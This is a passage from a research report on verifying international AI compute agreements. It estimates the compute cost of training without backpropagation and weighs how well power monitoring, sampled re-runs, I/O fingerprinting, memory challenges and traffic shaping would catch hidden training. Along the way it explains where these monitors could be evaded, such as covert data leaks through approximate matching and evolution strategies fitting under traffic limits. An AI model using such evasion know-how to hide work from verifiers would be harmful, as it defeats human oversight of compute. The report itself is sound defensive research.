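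An operator could also accept a weaker model. With a budget of 10²⁷ operations and a penalty of 100, the model would match one trained by backpropagation with 10²⁵ operations, about three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. With a penalty of 1,000, it would match one trained with 10²⁴, less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute. An operator facing a penalty in the thousands could therefore still train a small model, but not a new frontier model.

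### Post-training is much cheaper

The measured compute penalties in reinforcement learning are small. In the Countdown comparison on one GPU, EGGROLL processed nearly eleven times as many answers as GRPO. Each answer took a quarter as many operations by Ba and colleagues' count, so EGGROLL used about 2.7 times as much compute in total. Because it also scored higher, its penalty at equal accuracy was lower than 2.7.

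Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Its average score on five tests rose from 28.0 to 41.4, the same average that another team had reported for ordinary reinforcement learning. At the high end, the tool-use experiment described earlier used about nine times as much compute as backpropagation. Most of these results fall between 1 and 10 times the compute of backpropagation.

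If post-training a frontier model took 10²⁶ operations with backpropagation, 100,000 H100s could finish it in about a month. If training without backpropagation took 10 times as many operations, the same chips would need nine and a half months and about 1 TWh of electricity. A developer that already had the chips to serve the model could afford that run.

The main uncertainty is the length of the run. One of the largest comparisons by Sarkar and colleagues used 128 GPUs for 24 hours. Even at the rate assumed above, that is less than 1/20,000 of 10²⁶ operations. Because noise builds up in the weights, the penalty could exceed a factor of 10 in a very long run, even if it doesn't grow with the size of the model.

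### Many small experts

The lowest pretraining penalties in the fits, 230 to 1,070, are for two experts of 4.2 million parameters each. Matching DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 160,000 experts that small, and the result would not be a comparable model. In tests by Chaubard and colleagues, splitting one model into eight experts raised the loss by about 0.23 bits per byte even with backpropagation.

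A thousand experts of 1 billion parameters each would be more useful. But if the penalty grows in proportion to expert size, even the most optimistic fit puts it at a factor of about 54,000. An operator who wanted a collection of small models could train each one with backpropagation inside a single group of chips, using far less compute.

### Could a better algorithm change the estimate?

Liu and colleagues think researchers have given up on the method too early, and they blame much of its poor record on narrow research. Of the ten papers they reviewed, only one fully weighed the accuracy of its gradient estimates against the number of forward passes required, and none compared its method with forward gradients. They want methods whose compute requirements grow more slowly than the number of parameters, and they suggest choosing directions with more structure and reusing earlier tests.

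Peng and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that, when the effective dimension is low enough, the simple two-point method is within a constant factor of the best possible randomised method of this kind. On the hardest problems, this holds even for algorithms that can measure exact slopes, as forward gradients do. To do much better, an algorithm would have to exploit some further regularity in the losses of language models.

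*Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tong and Chen, 2026) uses the results of earlier tests to work out which directions matter for a task, then concentrates the search on them. This reduced the noise and sped up fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, but the paper reports no pretraining results. Pretraining is harder because the useful directions have to be found before the model has learned much, and the tests needed to find them also take compute.

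An algorithm could avoid the bounds by using more information from each forward pass. The bounds assume that a test returns only a loss, or a loss and a few slopes, but a forward pass also computes every layer's activations and a separate loss for each token. Local learning rules use some of this information. SOLO, the block-wise method, had a penalty of only about 1.3, including both its extra computation and the compute needed to close its small gap in loss. However, it still uses backpropagation inside each block.

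AI systems that do research may speed up the search for better methods, but the bounds apply to any algorithm they find. Post-training seems likely to improve further, because the compute penalty is already small and many groups are working on it. Compute-efficient pretraining from loss values alone would require language models to have a low effective rank from the start of training, and pretraining results so far show little sign of that.

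## What would such a run still reveal, and which checks work whatever the algorithm?

Training a model without backpropagation still takes a great deal of computation and still changes the model's weights. Both leave traces, but nobody has published a test of a detector on such a run. Other checks compare the work an operator declares with everything its chips did, so they don't depend on how the model learns. Most of these exist only as designs.

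### What remains visible

Energy use and chip-hours are the hardest traces for an operator to avoid. If training without backpropagation took 1,000 times as much compute, pretraining a frontier model would require far more chips than anyone could hide. Post-training needs far fewer chips, and a cluster running an evolution strategy probably draws about as much power as one serving users. A verifier could detect such a run from its energy use only by knowing how much energy the declared work should have taken.

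Changing weights are a more specific sign, because a served model's weights stay fixed until the operator installs a new version. The power dip that Gargiulo and Kulp detected at each optimizer update could look different without backpropagation. MeZO goes through all the weights four times per step, with only two forward passes in between, so it might be easier to spot than Adam. EGGROLL rewrites the weights once per update and never builds its altered copies.

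An evolution strategy also works in synchronised rounds, but they can be much slower than ordinary training steps. The facility-level method of Kimpson and colleagues looks for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. A round of reinforcement learning lasts as long as its longest answer, and a 5,000-token answer takes about 56 seconds at 90 tokens per second. That rhythm would be more than fifteen times slower than the slowest one the method looks for. A verifier could search for slower rhythms but would need longer recordings, because five minutes of readings would contain only five rounds.

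Incoming training data is a weak sign of a training run. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design brief with an AI-generated appendix, estimates that one rack of 72 GPUs can process about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, spread over three months, would arrive about as fast as four such racks can process prompts. Evolution strategies need even less text for the same amount of computation, because many copies of the model process the same passages.

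The clearest sign of such a run may be that the facility uses as much power as a busy serving cluster but sends out almost no text. An update that tests 32 copies of the model on 64 problems each produces 2,048 answers, and none of them goes to a customer.

| Trace | Does ordinary serving leave it too? | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained energy use and chip-hours | Yes | Power readings and chip counters, on ordinary training |
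| Weights that keep changing | Only when the operator installs a new model | Power dips at optimizer updates, on ordinary training |
| Synchronised rounds | Sometimes | Facility power meter, on simulated ordinary training |
| Traffic within each copy of a large model | Yes | None that separates training from serving |
| Incoming training data | Yes, as prompts | None |
| Computation without matching answers | Not if the operator's records are complete | None |

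### Adding these methods to the benchmarks

Like the workloads of Rahman and Tajdari, Kimpson's 62 recordings of GPU current include no evolution strategy or zeroth-order optimizer.

Filling this gap would be cheap. Rahman and Tajdari's whole study took about 117 GPU-hours, or a few hundred dollars at $2 to $4 per hour. They have released the code for their workloads and invited other researchers to try to defeat the classifier. Code for MeZO and for Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy is also public. A useful extension might go as follows:

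1. Choose methods that load the hardware differently, such as MeZO with one direction per update, an evolution strategy with about 30 copies for reinforcement learning, and EGGROLL with a large population.
2. Pair each run with ordinary serving of the same model, using the same batch sizes and answer lengths. Repeat each run with the updates discarded, as Kimpson did for some ordinary training runs, to find out whether a detector responds to the learning or only to the load.
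3. Record the chip counters, the supply current and the network traffic at the same time, on one GPU, on eight, and across several machines.
4. Test the existing classifier without showing it any of these methods. Then refit it with all but one of them and test it on the one left out.
5. Report how many runs it detects at a false-alarm rate that a verifier could tolerate over weeks of monitoring.

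If the existing classifier missed these runs, the reason might only be that its training data included nothing like them. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection of one family of disguised training rose from 0% to 100% once the classifier was trained on examples of it. It would be more serious if a classifier retrained on examples of these runs still missed them, because that would suggest that the counters don't record a usable difference.

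Kimpson's detector is a promising candidate for the test, because it flags anything that looks different from recordings of the declared work. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

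The detector also flagged every window of prompt processing when Kimpson left that activity out of the recordings, so it can react to unfamiliar work that involves no backward pass. It might still miss an evolution strategy, which spends most of its time generating text much as a served model does. A legitimate new workload would also set off the alarm. If an operator trained a model while the verifier was making the recordings, the detector could later miss training without any sign of a fault.

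### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier who can check what the chips computed doesn't need to recognise training from its side effects. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way for two rival states to do this without trusting each other's chips. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The system would work as follows:

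1. Network taps copy all the traffic into and out of a group of chips.
2. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that different data would almost never share. It sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a log of the model and settings behind each answer.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed set of machines inside the data centre.
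5. Those machines check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and release only a verdict.

Suppose a log entry records that an approved model received a prompt and wrote a 300-token answer. The sealed machines run the approved model on the same prompt. If an altered copy had written the logged answer, the two answers would probably differ, whether backpropagation or random perturbation had altered the weights.

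If copies of a model were in different groups, the scores they exchange would also have to pass the taps. Measuring traffic volume wouldn't reveal these scores because they are so short. But Cankaya wants operators to account for almost all outgoing traffic, so even short messages would need an explanation.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is

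1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The verifier needs 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the records, and 3,000 if the problem affects 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the facility, but the same percentage represents more hidden work at a larger one. If a million H100s each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 1% of their capacity is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That would be enough for a substantial post-training run even if the algorithm needed 10 times as much compute as backpropagation, so large fleets need more checks.

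A re-run may not match the original exactly, because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the order of additions affects the result. An approximate match might be enough to rule out a completely different model, but it might not rule out the altered copies in an evolution strategy, which are very similar to the approved model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes a demonstration by Cankaya that a verifier can reproduce outputs exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator records the relevant settings. These include the type of chip, the software versions, how the model was split across chips and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so this requires little extra logging.

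Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For serving models, each tapped group could be a pod of a few hundred chips, so the heavy traffic within a model would not pass through the taps. Declared training would need larger groups or taps on much faster links. The operator would also have to store its traffic, admit inspectors and accept physical monitoring.

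Most of the parts are available, but nobody has built the whole system. Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the sealed machines, although they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. An A100 could run the same pass in under a second. A political difficulty would remain even with perfect equipment. A failed match could come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip, so the parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate it.

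### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. Its gateway hashes the traffic, overwrites the parts of each packet that could hold a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't convey one. Glass splitters let the operator and the verifier watch each other's equipment, and the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

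These checks are meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out. A secretly trained model is of little use to its owner if it can't leave the building or serve users. Its weights would have to pass through the gateway to leave, and a large model can take up a terabyte. If the model stayed and served users, re-running a sample of its answers would show that the approved model hadn't produced them.

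Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway doesn't stop the training itself. They also don't try to remove hidden messages from incoming traffic, because prompts can contain anything. Reinforcement learning needs little from outside once the starting model is in place, so a run could continue behind the gateway unless something else revealed it.

Approximate matching is the main weakness for outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the small mismatches a verifier would have to tolerate could let through about 40 megabits per second of hidden data from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. They judge this rate by how long it would take to steal a model, which is nearly three days for one terabyte. Evolution strategies exchange far less data than that, so a leak that seems tolerable for model theft may still be large enough to support this kind of training. Exact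 matching would close most of the leak.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small engineering team a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. So far they have only a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single data-centre link often runs at 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed. The design also assumes that no other communication channel exists, and guards and sensors would have to make sure of that.

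### Accounting for compute and memory

Checking the records can't reveal work that was never recorded. Reasoning in an appendix to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would cover this gap. If the verified work took up all of a cluster's time and capacity, the cluster had none left for anything else. How much a hidden run could achieve then depends on how much capacity remains unexplained and how much more compute the method needs than backpropagation.

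The table applies this to 100,000 H100s over a year, again at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each. The last two columns show how much ordinary training with backpropagation would achieve the same result. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Unexplained share of capacity | Hidden operations | Equivalent post-training, penalty of 10 | Equivalent pretraining, penalty of 1,000 |
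|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 5.9% | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²² |
| 20% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The 5.9% row uses the tightest bound that Kimpson, Baker and Graham got by combining power readings with re-runs of the declared work. A gap that size would allow hidden pretraining worth about 2% of DeepSeek-V3's, which poses little threat. It would allow far more post-training, so an agreement that bans all further training of existing models would need much tighter accounting.

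Defining full capacity is also difficult. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack generating replies as fast as it can produces about 100,000 tokens per second from a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, that takes only about 11% of the rack's peak arithmetic, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. A rack could therefore be serving users at full speed while most of its arithmetic units sit idle. Cankaya suggests simulating memory capacity and bandwidth use as well as arithmetic, then comparing the result with the tokens the hardware produced. Other researchers are working on this, but Cankaya's draft contains no results yet.

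Memory challenges could reveal changing weights more directly. A verifier could ask about an approved model's weights instead of random data, which Monfared and colleagues use. A chip whose only copy of those weights had changed would return the wrong answer. Asking at random moments takes less power and computation than asking all the time.

A correct answer would show that the machine held the approved weights, but it wouldn't rule out other contents. In Lucid Computing's example, a rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory and the model takes up 6 TB. Serving uses the remaining 7.5 TB for caches, but that space could hold a second copy of the model, and a forward-only method needs little more memory than that. To rule out a second copy, the verifier would have to fill the spare memory, which would slow legitimate service.

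Cankaya also describes wiping a pod by filling all its memory with random data and then checking that the data is there. This would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the disks, and would erase any unapproved model. But a MeZO run's progress can fit in less than 0.1 MB of seeds and slopes, so wiping helps only if the verifier also accounts for whatever the operator loads afterwards. Engineers have begun early tests of wiping. Some of these checks would also require a network probe that can distinguish data held in one server from data held in its neighbour, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this.

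### Approved models and declared training

A verifier could compare the work with an approved list of models. Before using a model, even internally, the operator would register a hash of its weights, and every sampled answer would then have to come from a registered model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists this among the claims that tapped traffic could prove, along with the claim that nobody is running unreported training, even inside a single server or rack.

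Checking against the list could catch a forward-only run while it is happening, because the altered copies don't match any registered model, or afterwards, because the improved model doesn't match one either. The later check matters more if the run itself produced no traffic, since the operator presumably wanted to use the result.

The main burden on the operator would be delay, because companies often update their models and fine-tune versions for particular customers, and each version would need registering before anyone could use it. Checking a model against the list is simple, but deciding whether to add a new one takes judgement. The list also can't be enforced outside monitored facilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that small changes to a model take relatively little computing power, so fine-tuning is nearly impossible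 to govern fully once many people have the weights.

An agreement could also allow training if the operator declared it. Harack and colleagues describe a training transcript, a complete record of the data, settings and successive versions of a model that a verifier could use to confirm how the model was made. Zeroth-order methods might make this easier. The verifier would need the starting weights, the seeds, the scores and the training text. It could re-run a random sample of the tests to confirm the scores, then rebuild the updates to check whether they lead to the declared model. Re-running part of an ordinary run, by contrast, means starting from a stored copy of its weights and optimizer state and repeating its backward passes.

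Harack and colleagues thought that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified when they wrote, but that five years of serious effort could change that. Equipment outside the chips, such as network taps, might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware.

### Limits on the size of a group of chips

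A simpler approach restricts how operators arrange their hardware. Harack and colleagues describe a "fixed set" policy, under which operators keep chips in a set configuration that makes very large models more expensive to train. They also mention limits on how many chips may be in one place, and cite an estimate by Scher and Thiergart that such arrangements could make forbidden training about a hundred times as expensive. Inspectors would learn little about the operator's work, but legitimate projects would also suffer, and the hardware might be hard to rearrange if the rules changed.

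The limits would restrain a forward-only run mainly by restricting the size of the model. If the hundredfold cost comes from slow links between groups, a method that exchanges only scores would avoid much of it. But if the model is too large for one group, activations would still have to cross those links in every forward pass. Forward-only methods need little more memory than serving, so a group just large enough to serve a model is also large enough to train it this way.

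Many groups of chips can't train the model they were built for with backpropagation, but a group built for a very large model has room to train a smaller one. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, one rack performs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training with ordinary backpropagation in about four and a half months. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer state would fit in the rack's memory. An operator with such a rack would have no reason to pretrain a model of that size without backpropagation.

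Ordinary training can also be spread across many small groups of hardware. A simulation study summarised by MIRI found that less than $4 billion of hardware, in groups too small to trigger monitoring, could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Limits on group size are therefore weak on their own, even against training that uses backpropagation. They work better when combined with restrictions on communication between the groups.

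### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's proposal combines these two kinds of restriction. Unlike re-running the work, it would slow a particular kind of training without checking what the chips compute. Operators would divide their chips into pods, such as racks of 72 GPUs, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Equipment at the edge of each pod would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, at least twice the brief's estimate for the heaviest serving. A router would send each request to a random pod, so one pod couldn't reliably pass data to another.

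The brief estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of today's frontier models, would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours under these rules. Its central estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Claude, an AI research tool, generated the appendix containing these calculations, which the company describes as engineering estimates, not proofs.

The 350-fold figure assumes conventional training. With 8 bytes per parameter, the model needs 480 TB, so it has to span at least 16 pods even if each uses its slower memory too. Every token then sends activations forward and error signals back between pods. The appendix calculates the slowdown as

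(tokens per second × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) / (share of pods that can use the data × traffic limit)

With 12,000 tokens per second, 30 crossings, 8 kB per crossing (after fourfold compression), a share of one in 16 and a limit of 125 MB per second, this comes to about 370.

The same formula gives a much smaller slowdown for a forward-only method, a factor of 5 to 10. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 60 TB and fit in two or three pods. Each token then needs only one or two crossings, and a random pod is much more likely to hold the part of the model that needs the data. Forward passes alone would process about 36,000 tokens per second without the limit.

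That would matter if the method were otherwise efficient, but its compute penalty multiplies the slowdown. Forward-only pretraining would be the cheaper way around the rules only if that penalty were below a factor of roughly 40 to 80, and the available evidence suggests it is in the thousands. The method's inefficiency, rather than the traffic limit, would therefore provide most of the deterrence against training a new frontier model this way, and a much more efficient algorithm would remove that deterrence.

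Limiting traffic between pods does less to prevent post-training, because the permitted model already fits in one pod. The brief states that it doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside a pod, or training any model small enough to fit there. Across pods, an evolution strategy's scores would fit easily under the traffic limit, even with a population of a million. Random routing would hardly hinder it, because every copy of the model needs the same scores. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker than those of recomputation, particularly for "an entirely new methodology".

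The design uses standard network equipment, gives the verifier no access to weights or users' data, and avoids the need to reproduce results exactly. The heaviest burden on operators is that pods could only answer requests, so web searches and other tools would have to run elsewhere. Auditors would also need to control which pods share a router and reshuffle them regularly, because the brief's estimate could otherwise fall to about 25. Nobody has built the system or tested it against a determined opponent, although the company is working on a prototype. The company presents traffic shaping as a first phase that operators could install quickly, with recomputation to follow for training inside a pod.
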